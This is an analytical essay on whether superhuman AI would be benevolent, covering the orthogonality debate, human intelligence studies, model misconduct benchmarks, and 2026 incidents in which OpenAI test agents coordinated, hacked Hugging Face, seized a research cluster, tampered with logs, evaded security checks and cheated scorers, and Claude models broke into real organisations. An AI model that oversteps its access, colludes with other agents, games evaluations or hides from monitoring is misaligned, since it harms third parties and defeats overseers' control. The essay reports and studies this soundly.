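Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claim that the standard argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in a different sense in each of its two premises. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that an agent's intelligence hardly limits what it can want. They don't claim that superhuman AI would be good.

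Müller and Cannon think each premise is true when read charitably, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI that escaped human control would need general intelligence, meaning the full range of human abilities and more. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. A chess program has only instrumental intelligence, but an adult playing chess with a small child can step back from the game and let the child win, because the point is for both of them to enjoy it.

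Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. It threatens nobody as long as it thinks only about the board. To become dangerous, it has to realise that it could win by bribing its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why an AI capable of these thoughts couldn't also think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

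One possible answer is that no goal is better than any other, so the AI would have nothing to discover. Müller and Cannon reply that people who warn about AI would then have to say that extinction is bad only by their own standards, a view these people haven't stated or defended. Another answer is that the AI might recognise what is right without being motivated to act on it. Kant thought that greater rationality brought both moral insight and the motivation to follow it, while Hume denied this. Müller and Cannon accept that Hume might be right, but think the argument for AI risk would then need a new premise and a defence of it.

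Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. An AI that wants paperclips could consider protecting ecosystems instead. But it would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips, so it would usually keep its original goal. It might switch if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found and offered a huge number of them in return for the change.

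Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from coming to believe it. A more intelligent person is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, the Go program could consider whether killing everyone has "negative utility" and conclude that it doesn't, because for this program utility means games won. If we pointed out that killing people violates the Ten Commandments, it could agree without changing its plans.

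For the AI to change its mind, Häggström thinks three things would all have to be true:

- There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are. He calls this moral cognitivism, though philosophers usually use the term for the view that moral claims can be true or false.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that learns them is compelled to act on them (a strong form of moral internalism).

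He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it holds. Most academic philosophers lean towards moral realism, but they are divided on whether moral judgements necessarily motivate people. Even those who think they do often mean only that a judgement provides some motivation. Other desires can outweigh it, as they do for the many people who believe they should give more to charity but don't.

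Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI could have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which would be false if the Tall Order were true. Intermediate cases are also possible. An AI's goals might change as it reflects and settle into one of several stable sets, in which case developers would have to start it with goals close to a good set.

Müller and Cannon are right that a superhuman AI could question its goals. But when people question a goal, they usually judge it by other things they care about. For example, an adult who lets a child win at Go already wants the child to be happy. An AI that cared only about winning at Go would have no such reason to lose, unless moral truths can motivate an agent by themselves.

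Even a perfectly moral AI might not preserve humans. Müller and Cannon accept that a superintelligent being might conclude that human extinction is ethically best. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a world in which only pleasure has value. A perfectly moral AI would then turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the most efficient choice.

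### Cooperation between clever players

The strategic argument works for selfish agents too, because people who meet repeatedly can both gain by cooperating. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) tested whether more intelligent people are better at this in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, a study of 792 people. For the main comparison, they split people into higher- and lower-scoring groups based on a reasoning test, without telling them why, and had them play games for money within their group.

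One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, they got 48 points each, and if both defected, they got 25 each. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. After each round, there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner, so players could expect an average of three more.

Defecting against a cooperative partner therefore gains 2 points immediately. If the partner responds by defecting for the rest of the match, the original defector loses 23 points in each later round, for an average total of 69.

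The two groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but later the higher-scoring group cooperated 80–90% of the time and the lower-scoring group about 40%. Proto and colleagues found that the lower-scoring players were more likely to defect just after both partners had cooperated, which gained them 2 points but lost them many more. In games where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, the groups did about equally well.

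The higher-scoring players don't seem to have been kinder. Both groups were about equally likely to say they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. When the chance of another round was only 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. Intelligence apparently helped people stick to cooperation when it was profitable, which it was because their partners could punish them for not cooperating.

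A superhuman AI might not face punishment. Suppose one player in this game could defect and the other could only keep cooperating. A clever player would notice that defecting would earn 50 points a round instead of 48, or 200 over an average match instead of 192.

The players in that experiment didn't know how intelligent their partners were. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people do know, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They recruited 430 people, of whom 100 played the same prisoner's dilemma, and showed some of them roughly how their partner had scored on a reasoning test. This cut the odds that a player would begin a match by cooperating by about 70%. A cut of that size would lower a 60% chance to 31%.

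The more intelligent partner in each pair was mainly responsible for the drop. These players eventually learned that defecting was unprofitable, and cooperation recovered. Lambrecht and colleagues also had people play a game in which both players wanted to reach an agreement but preferred different ones. The more intelligent players tried to force their preferred agreement when the possible agreements were moderately unequal, but conceded more often when the agreements were very unequal.

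Knowing that they were cleverer made people harsher in some situations and more generous in others. The recovery of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is reassuring, but people learned to cooperate by losing money to partners who could retaliate. An AI whose partners couldn't retaliate would not learn to cooperate this way.

### Intelligence and character in people

Psychologists have also looked for a direct link between intelligence and bad character. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, combined 48 samples totalling 10,313 people. The "dark triad" consists of Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism and psychopathy. One hypothesis was that clever people are more exploitative because they can get away with it. Another was that less clever people manipulate others because they can't succeed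 in other ways.

The data supported neither. The average correlations between intelligence and the three traits ranged from −.05 to .03, on a scale from −1 to 1. Even a correlation of .05 accounts for only 0.25% of the variation between people. However, O'Boyle and colleagues left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, and many of the studies relied on self-reports, which are a poor measure of dishonesty.

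*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) combined 143 studies, including some of offenders, and found that intelligence had a correlation of −.075 with psychopathy and about zero with narcissism and Machiavellianism. More intelligent people were slightly less impulsive and criminal, but no less inclined to charm and manipulate others. The link with psychopathy could be stronger, since pooling the original data from seven of the studies gave −.32. Clearer Thinking also found stronger links in its own sample of 701 people, where intelligence correlated −.20 with narcissism and −.24 with sadism, but almost not at all with Machiavellianism.

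If the figure of −.075 held far beyond the human range, someone 150 IQ points above average would typically be less psychopathic than about 77% of people. An extrapolation that far is not trustworthy, but even if it were correct, this person would be only moderately better than average. There would also be no reason to expect them to be less manipulative, and manipulation is one of the things people most fear from superhuman AI.

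Some intelligent people have done terrible things. Before the main Nuremberg trial, a prison psychologist gave an IQ test to the leading Nazis held there. Their average was about 128, and Hermann Göring scored 138. Their intelligence clearly didn't make them good, though the scores don't show that intelligence makes people worse, since leaders of most kinds tend to score well.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* makes a more hopeful argument from history. It describes long declines in violence and attributes them partly to an "escalator of reason". Average IQ test scores rose for decades in many countries, a trend called the Flynn effect (discussed in Big Think's review of the book, *Blogging Better Angels*). Pinker suggests that the twentieth century also saw a "moral Flynn effect", in which better abstract reasoning led people to give less priority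 to their own interests and to start treating violence as a problem to solve.

Another review on Big Think objects that evolutionary psychology, which Pinker otherwise draws on, gives reason a much smaller role in human behaviour than he does. In *Swords into Syllogisms*, Hendrickson (2013) points out that Pinker counts the erosion of family, tribe, tradition and religion as progress, and so isn't neutral about modernity. Other critics blame the Enlightenment for slavery, imperialism and genocide. In *Enlightenment Wars*, Pinker replies that these are as old as civilisation, and that people began to single them out as wrongs only during the Enlightenment.

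That reply is fair, but the timing is a problem for Pinker's claim about IQ. Murder rates in western Europe fell enormously between the late Middle Ages and the nineteenth century, before IQ tests existed. In the first half of the twentieth century, scores were already rising in some of the countries that fought two world wars. Governments, trade and literacy changed over the same centuries, and Pinker gives them some of the credit for the decline in violence. Better reasoning may well have helped, but we can't tell from this history how much.

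### What people have in common

Even a strong correlation between intelligence and benevolence in people might not extend to AI. Nearly everyone in these studies had human instincts, grew up among other people and needed their help. Perhaps intelligence makes people behave better only because they already feel some sympathy, care about their reputation and have something to lose. If so, greater intelligence might not improve the behavior of an agent that lacks those things.

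In a passage quoted in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Bostrom similarly argues that a member of an intelligent social species might be loyal to its group and resent free-riders, but an artificial mind needn't care about such things at all. The forum post accepts that such a mind is possible, but criticizes people for then treating it as likely.

Chimpanzees and bonobos, our closest relatives, show how much instincts can matter. They are about equally related to humans, and neither is clearly more intelligent than the other. Yet researchers who pooled decades of field observations counted 152 known or suspected killings by chimpanzees and only one suspected killing by bonobos. They had watched more chimpanzee groups than bonobo groups, but that imbalance was far too small to explain the difference in killings.

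AI systems may learn human values from human text. That would be a reason to expect decent behaviour from any AI that had learned from such text, whatever its intelligence, so it supports the human-data default rather than the claim that greater intelligence brings greater benevolence.

### Whether more capable models behave better

AI models don't share human instincts or childhoods, so they allow a more direct test of whether greater intelligence brings greater benevolence. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) is a good place to start.

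The benchmark gives AI agents performance targets that they can meet by breaking rules. In 12.5% of cases, the larger model in OpenAI's gpt-oss family behaved unsafely where the smaller one had been safe. In 16.2% of cases, the larger model in Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family was safe where the smaller one had failed, and the reverse happened in only 1.2%. More capability can help a model game its target, or help it recognize the harm that a shortcut would cause.

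*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) tested ten models in situations that gave them an incentive to break rules. Their misconduct rates ranged from 22% to 98%, and eight models exceeded 65%. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, both classed as high performers in the study, tended to get around restrictions in several steps, while DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller Qwen model tended to break them openly. Greater capability seemed to change the kind of misconduct without eliminating it.

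These comparisons can't isolate the effect of capability, because the models also differ in training. A company with a stronger model may also have spent more on teaching it to behave. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing one model's conduct and checking whether its abilities change too.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training two models to act like malicious characters hardly changed their scores on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training models against their own beliefs could make them misbehave while their MMLU scores stayed within about one point, though they became somewhat worse at following instructions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared changes in capability with changes in four kinds of bad behaviour across many retrained models. The correlations ranged from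 −.04 to −.27, so models that lost more ability tended to behave slightly worse. The benevolence default predicts a correlation in this direction, but a damaged model can look badly behaved when it is only confused.

The experiments show that a little training can make a model behave much worse without making it less knowledgeable. But all these models are far from superhuman, so the experiments can't show what a far more capable AI would conclude if it thought carefully about its goals.

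A capable model may score better on a test without having better motives, because it may detect the test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that training cut the rate at which the o3 model secretly broke rules from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced misconduct. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear outside tests.

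Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-motivated model passes a test 95% of the time and a badly motivated one passes 20% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is well motivated by 4.75. Now suppose the badly motivated model recognises 90% of tests and behaves as well as the well-motivated model in those. It passes 87.5% of the time, and a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.09. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence of good motives when models are better at recognising tests.

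### How likely moral convergence would have to be

Häggström concludes that the Tall Order lowers the risk from AI without removing it, because it might be false. We can work out by how much. Let m be the probability that a superhuman AI would discover moral truths and act on them, r the risk of catastrophe if it wouldn't, and h the risk if it would. Then

overall risk = (1 − m) × r + m × h

The last term isn't zero, because moral truth might not require an AI to spare humans, or an AI might become powerful before it was wise enough to discover that truth. The table compares someone who would otherwise put the risk at 20% with someone who would otherwise put it at 99%, assuming h is 2%.

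| Probability of moral convergence | Risk if r is 20% | Risk if r is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2% | 89.3% |
| 50% | 11.0% | 50.5% |
| 90% | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| 99% | 2.2% | 3.0% |

Suppose someone thinks moral realism has a 60% chance of being true. If it is true, they think there is a 50% chance that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn the moral truths, and if it could, a 30% chance that it would have to act on them. The chance that all three hold is then 9%. Even if that would eliminate the risk from superhuman AI, a 20% risk would fall only to about 18%. Halving the risk would require a 50% chance that all three hold.

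Even if a superhuman AI were certain to find moral truths and act on them, the risk would not fall below h, the chance that those truths don't favour keeping humans alive. To reach the sceptical forecasters' 0.12%, someone would have to be nearly certain that the AI would find and act on moral truths, and also that those truths favour keeping humans alive. Only someone that confident can treat as extraordinary the claim that a superhuman AI would understand human suffering and cause it anyway.

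Convergence would also do less to keep humans in control than to keep them alive. An AI that knew what was right might see people making cruel or foolish decisions and start deciding for them.

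## Whether AI agents behave more like tools or like competitors

Nobody can yet observe a superhuman AI, but companies already build AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Under the technology default, these agents are tools and people's record of correcting inventions such as airliners and computer worms applies to them, while under the displacement default they are competitors and what happened to the moa or the Aztecs is a better guide.

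In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a tool and expect people's jobs to increasingly involve controlling it.

### Five features to look for

A tool does what someone sets it to do, and its failures come from bad design or careless use. A competitor pursues something that conflicts with what people want, and treats their control as an obstacle. Five features help tell them apart, and the trend to expect as agents improve depends on whether they are tools or competitors.

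| Feature | If agents are tools | If agents are competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Agents keep closer to their assigned tasks as developers correct them | Agents increasingly pursue aims that nobody gave them |
| Long plans | Plans get longer but end with the task | Plans outlast the task and include gaining access and resources |
| Self-copying | Copies run only where people start them | Agents set up copies beyond their operators' reach |
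| Response to correction | Most fixes work and last | Agents hide from monitoring, get round fixes and resist shutdown |
| Human upkeep | People supply power, chips and repairs, and can withdraw them | Agents secure their own supplies, or get people to provide them |

The last feature is the least decisive. Butterick argues in *Domination* that if an AI needed someone to maintain the power grid, the simplest option would be to use humans, who are plentiful and easy to manipulate. He expects such a system to cause no visible trouble for a long time and to keep people happy with rewards, as authoritarian rulers do. This is speculative, but it shows how an AI could depend on people and still dominate them.

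### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The company ran the agents without the full safeguards of its public products, but meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

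Agents that were stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for each other. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Over the following week, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

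The agents were surprisingly well organised. The one that started the main message board passed its work to a successor with the same task and a larger budget, and that successor then directed hundreds of other agents. Some agents recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably make the volunteers fail their own tasks.

Their apparent motive was to pass the test. Wijk and colleagues read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. Of these, 97 showed interest in the program that would score their work, and this was the main motive for about 60. Around 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

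Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and agents vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher from a hacked account. But in roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

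These findings have important limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. That model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about. The motive figures are therefore rough, and may make the agents' motives look better than they were.

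### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left them online.

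The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. It had noted that doing this on the real internet would be unacceptable, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. A newer research model realised that its target was real and stopped.

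Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That judgment seems fair for the two models that thought they were in a simulation. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going in all four of its runs, though in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic also has an interest in the milder interpretation, and no outsider had reviewed the transcripts at the time of its report.

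### How people found and stopped the agents

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack on its own. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to the police and published a warning on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. OpenAI staff began stopping the test runs that day, linked them to the Hugging Face attack the next day, and told the public on 21 July.

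OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. Their staff rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase an earlier message board, and restarted the tests. Agents then built a new board.

After the attack, OpenAI locked away the main model involved, paused reinforcement learning on models it planned to release, and delayed its largest training run. It now requires monitoring of agents' written reasoning in more of its training and testing. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. The two organisations it managed to contact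 hadn't noticed that Claude had broken in.

OpenAI paused training again in September. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites. In one case, they had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead links the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

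During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its improved systems, and they succeeded by using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these, and training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Later that month, METR and Redwood reported more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

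### Loss of control, or control regained

Stuart Russell, who named the gorilla problem, thinks people are already losing control. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, he points out that the agents broke into Hugging Face and also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly "the last one we get".

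Others see a familiar kind of security failure. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at a security company writes that security teams have spent decades dealing with networks whose rules forbid a route that the equipment leaves open. OpenAI also found that giving a model the instructions and software setup used for ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold in the same test. This is strong evidence that a fix works, although the test was OpenAI's own and was designed after the event.

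The five features give mixed evidence. The agents looked most like tools in their upkeep and copying. They ran on OpenAI's computers, OpenAI could stop them, and neither company reported a model copying itself to computers outside the company's control. One agent handed its project to a successor, so the project continued after that agent's run ended, but OpenAI had started both agents.

The agents looked more like competitors in their plans. OpenAI found that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. Of the 100 agents whose motives the investigators classified, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts.

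The agents' response to correction was mixed. At least a fifth were interested in tampering with the records of their actions, and many tried to get past automated security checks, but they seldom seemed motivated to deceive people.

Goals are the hardest feature to judge. The agents' original aim came from the test, which seems to support the tool reading. But in the standard paperclip story, somebody also assigns the AI its goal, and the danger comes from what the AI does to achieve it. Some of the agents' aims came from other agents. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this message as authorisation and ran the code, though no human had authorised anything.

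### How far to move

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack like the one in July had a 60% chance of happening by now if agents are early competitors, and a 20% chance if they are tools. Learning of the attack would then triple someone's odds that agents are competitors rather than tools.

Early competitors might also have shown clear signs of aims unrelated to any task, or tried hard to deceive people. Suppose there was a 40% chance of seeing neither if agents are competitors, and an 80% chance if they are tools. This favours "tool" by a factor of 2. Finally, suppose people had a 90% chance of regaining control if the agents were early competitors, and a 99% chance if they were tools. This favours "tool" by only 1.1. Together, the evidence favours "competitor" by

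3 / (2 × 1.1) ≈ 1.4

Someone who previously gave "competitor" a 20% chance would move to about 25%. The recovery matters so little because it is likely with either class of agent. Whatever an agent is trying to do, it will usually lose to its operators if it depends entirely on their computers.

The result depends most on the 20% chance given to tools behaving like this. If someone puts that chance at only 5%, the same calculation takes them from 20% to about 58%. Much of the disagreement about the incidents may therefore depend on how badly people expected a powerful but faulty tool to behave. Anthropic's breaches add little evidence, since both companies use similar methods and gave their agents similar tasks.

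Trends would be more informative than single events, but so far they conflict. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents and probing of its systems both increased over a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. But Anthropic's newest model was the only one of the three that stopped on its own, though Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents.

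The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. But the number of reports also depends on how many people use agents and how closely they watch them. People can also wrongly blame AI. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that a US cabinet secretary passed on a suspicion that superintelligence had caused several outages in November. The organisations affected traced them to ordinary faults, such as a software bug and the installation of a router.

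### Why conduct may change with ability

People could reconstruct the July attack largely because the agents were careless. They sent tens of thousands of readable messages, wrote out their reasoning, and had earlier caused an outage. A more capable agent might do none of these things. It might also have a realistic chance of keeping what it took, which would give it more reason to try. Dario Amodei has warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

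More capable agents could also behave better. Mythos 5 misjudged where it was, and the July agents misjudged how OpenAI would score them. Agents that understood their situation better might have stopped, as Anthropic's research model did, or recognised that their tasks were impossible and said so. OpenAI is now training its models to do this. We can't tell from these cases how the agents would behave if they didn't make such mistakes.

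Supervision may not keep up either. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their time controlling AI, but the METR and Redwood investigators already had to rely on an AI system to understand what other AI systems had done. With superhuman agents, people would depend more on such help and find it harder to check.

### Corporations and states

Corporations and states are another possible class besides tools and competitors. They can do things that no individual can, and individuals control them only partly. Boeing, for example, can design and build an airliner, which nobody could do alone. The agents in the July attack resembled a company in some ways, with managers, recruiters and a division of labour.

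People have sometimes lost control of corporations for long periods. The English Crown chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. The company conquered much of India, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773, but the Crown took over its territories only in 1858, after a huge rebellion. For decades, cigarette companies concealed what they knew about cancer. In 1998, the largest agreed to pay American states more than $200 billion.

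States are more powerful still, and some have killed millions of their own people. But a state needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The security forces did not shoot, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

If AI agents belong in the same class as corporations and states, we should expect partial control, serious abuses and corrections that take decades. Human extinction would be surprising, because no corporation or state has come close to causing it except through nuclear weapons. Complete human control would also be surprising. Individuals have never had that over large institutions, though most people live reasonably well under them.

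However, corporations and states are made of people, and much of our control over them depends on this. They can't think much faster than their members or survive without them. Political scientists have found that governments that live on oil revenue, and so need less from taxpayers, tend to be less democratic, though they disagree about how much of this is due to oil. An institution made of AI agents might need people even less than those governments do.

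Members of an institution can also expose it. Jeffrey Wigand, a former research executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, accused the company on American television in 1996 of misleading the public about its cigarettes. Among the agents on the July message board, the investigators found none that reported the others.

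## Who carries the burden of proof

People with different defaults can study an event like the July attack, agree on what happened, and still disagree almost as much as before. They then tend to argue about who has to supply the evidence. Each side treats its own default as what everyone should believe until someone refutes it, and asks the other side to do so.

### Two opposite demands

daveshap, who calls "AI will probably kill everyone" an extraordinary claim, puts the whole burden on the people who fear AI. He says he pressed them for data, theories or models that supported any of their premises, and that they had nothing. He dismisses the published examples of misbehaving models as artificial experiments, and the rest as speculation about technology that nobody has invented. He also notes that AI companies ignored a call in March 2023 for a six-month pause, and that nothing bad happened.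 He wrote this in 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

His own default is less comforting than this suggests. An AI could have a positive, negative or neutral attitude to humanity, and he thinks people would probably die unless it was positive, because even a neutral AI might treat us the way we treat ants. He is reassured that today's models are easy to correct and express concern for human life. Many of his opponents agree that current models are like this, but doubt that we can infer much from it about superhuman AI.

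*Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* instead puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects AI to be safe. If AI risk follows from five axioms, they have to show which one is false. But none of the five is certain enough to be called an axiom.

- "AI gets better, never worse." Researchers rarely lose a method once they have published it, so this is nearly true. As a commenter points out, it doesn't follow that AI will improve forever or soon surpass humans. (This gap doesn't matter if we are asking what would happen once superhuman AI exists.)
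- "Intelligence always helps." The post's evidence is that a slight edge in intelligence let humans dominate the Earth. But as the case of chimpanzees and mice suggests, an edge in intelligence may bring little power without tools and shared knowledge. An AI could have both.
- "No one knows how to align AI." Nobody has written a program that ranks outcomes by how good they are for humanity, but developers have got fairly decent behaviour without one. Another commenter argues that any AI worth selling must already respond to its users' wishes, and that this will stop being good enough only if superintelligence arrives suddenly. That seems too optimistic, because alignment could also fall behind gradually as people become less able to judge the AI's work.
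- "Resources are finite." This is true, but whether an AI would compete with people for them depends on what it wants and what taking them would cost.
- "AI cannot be stopped." This comes close to assuming the conclusion. OpenAI stopped the July agents without outthinking them, because it controlled the computers they ran on. A superhuman AI might get round that, but someone has to argue that it could.

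Someone who gave each of the five axioms a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would give all five together a 59% chance. At 80% each, the figure is 33%. Disaster could also happen in other ways, so these aren't estimates of the total risk. These numbers would be alarming, but they wouldn't make safety an extraordinary claim.

The commenter who objected that any conclusion looks ordinary to someone who accepts its premises thinks there is a simpler case for the same view. In the commenter's view, most people already believe that AI is dangerous, so the optimist holds the strange opinion. This is a fair point about which claim surprises people, but a popular belief can still be wrong.

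### Precedents and priors

Ted Sanders, one of the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, has a better reason for putting the burden of proof on the concerned side. He points out that nobody has built an AI with general human abilities, no technology has killed everyone, no technology that killed more than a million people has been cheap and easy to copy, and no supply chain has run entirely without people. Anyone who predicts a break with all these precedents has to explain why the future will be different. Sanders thinks this may be why concerned forecasters rely so heavily on long theoretical arguments.

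The first of these precedents is a reason to doubt that anyone will build superhuman AI, but it gives no reason to think such an AI would be safe. If we assume someone has built it, both sides are predicting something new, because people have never kept control of anything that could outthink them either. The precedent about supply chains is still useful, because an AI that needs people to maintain its hardware has a reason to keep some of them alive.

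In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021) suggests a way to measure a burden of proof. He thinks that when a claim strikes us as too wild, there is usually a simple way of looking at it that makes it seem very unlikely. If a founder says her startup will be the next Google, we can point to the huge number of startups that weren't. That gives us a prior, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to move from that prior to the claim.

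Karnofsky tests this on his own view that there is at least a 15% chance that this century is the most important one. If there will be 100,000 human centuries, the prior is 1 in 100,000, and he needs a Bayes factor of about 18,000 to reach 15%. But if humanity is likely to spread through the galaxy within the next 1,000 centuries or so, the prior for any one of them rises to about 1 in 1,000, and a factor of about 176 is enough. He is writing about when powerful AI will arrive, but the same method works for whether it will be hostile. Anyone who says "the burden of proof is on you" should be able to state their prior and defend it.

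### Putting the whole burden on one hypothesis

Häggström calls people who skip this step "vulgopopperians", after the philosopher of science Karl Popper. Popper pointed out that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. A vulgopopperian finds a similar asymmetry in every dispute. He puts the whole burden of proof on the hypothesis he dislikes and takes the other for granted until someone conclusively proves him wrong.

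Häggström gives the example of a seminar where two colleagues discussed whether people could build superintelligence by 2100. They treated superintelligence like the black swan and held that, until someone built one, we could assume nobody would. They dismissed contrary arguments as showing "mere logical possibility". Häggström then imagines someone with the opposite view, who insists that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be some provable obstacle. Until someone finds that obstacle, this person assumes that people will succeed. Häggström thinks the two positions are equally arbitrary.

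People take the same two positions in the dispute about hostile AI. Some won't worry until they see a superhuman AI attack people, while others want proof that no superhuman AI ever could before they stop worrying.

One of the colleagues later compared the risk from AI to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström answered that physicists had published strong arguments that the collider was safe, and that nobody had done the same for AI. This is a good answer, because people could dismiss the black hole only after someone had shown that it was very unlikely. But treating two hypotheses evenly means that both sides must give reasons, not that each hypothesis gets a probability of 50%.

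Many people never state a default. In a mid-2022 survey, 48% of researchers who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences gave at least a 10% chance that the long-term effects of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Someone who believes this can't consistently treat catastrophe as an extraordinary claim. Yet the field mostly carried on as usual, apparently assuming, without saying so, that things will go well and that nobody needs to change course without overwhelming evidence. People may also be waiting for an unmistakable alarm, and each may take the others' calm as a sign that there isn't one.

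That explanation is plausible, though only about 17% of the researchers contacted answered the survey. Some respondents may also have given a number without holding any firm belief, because they don't count abstract arguments as evidence.

### Belief and action

These disputes often mix up two burdens. The burden of belief is about how probable an outcome is, and anyone who wants to change another person's estimate has to give reasons. The burden of action is about who must show what before a company goes ahead. High stakes can shift the burden of action, but they don't make extinction more likely.

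Yudkowsky illustrated the difference in 2001 with a toll bridge. An accountant and an engineer can agree on the most likely number of drivers, but a cautious accountant assumes half as many as expected, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many as expected, most of them in heavy trucks.

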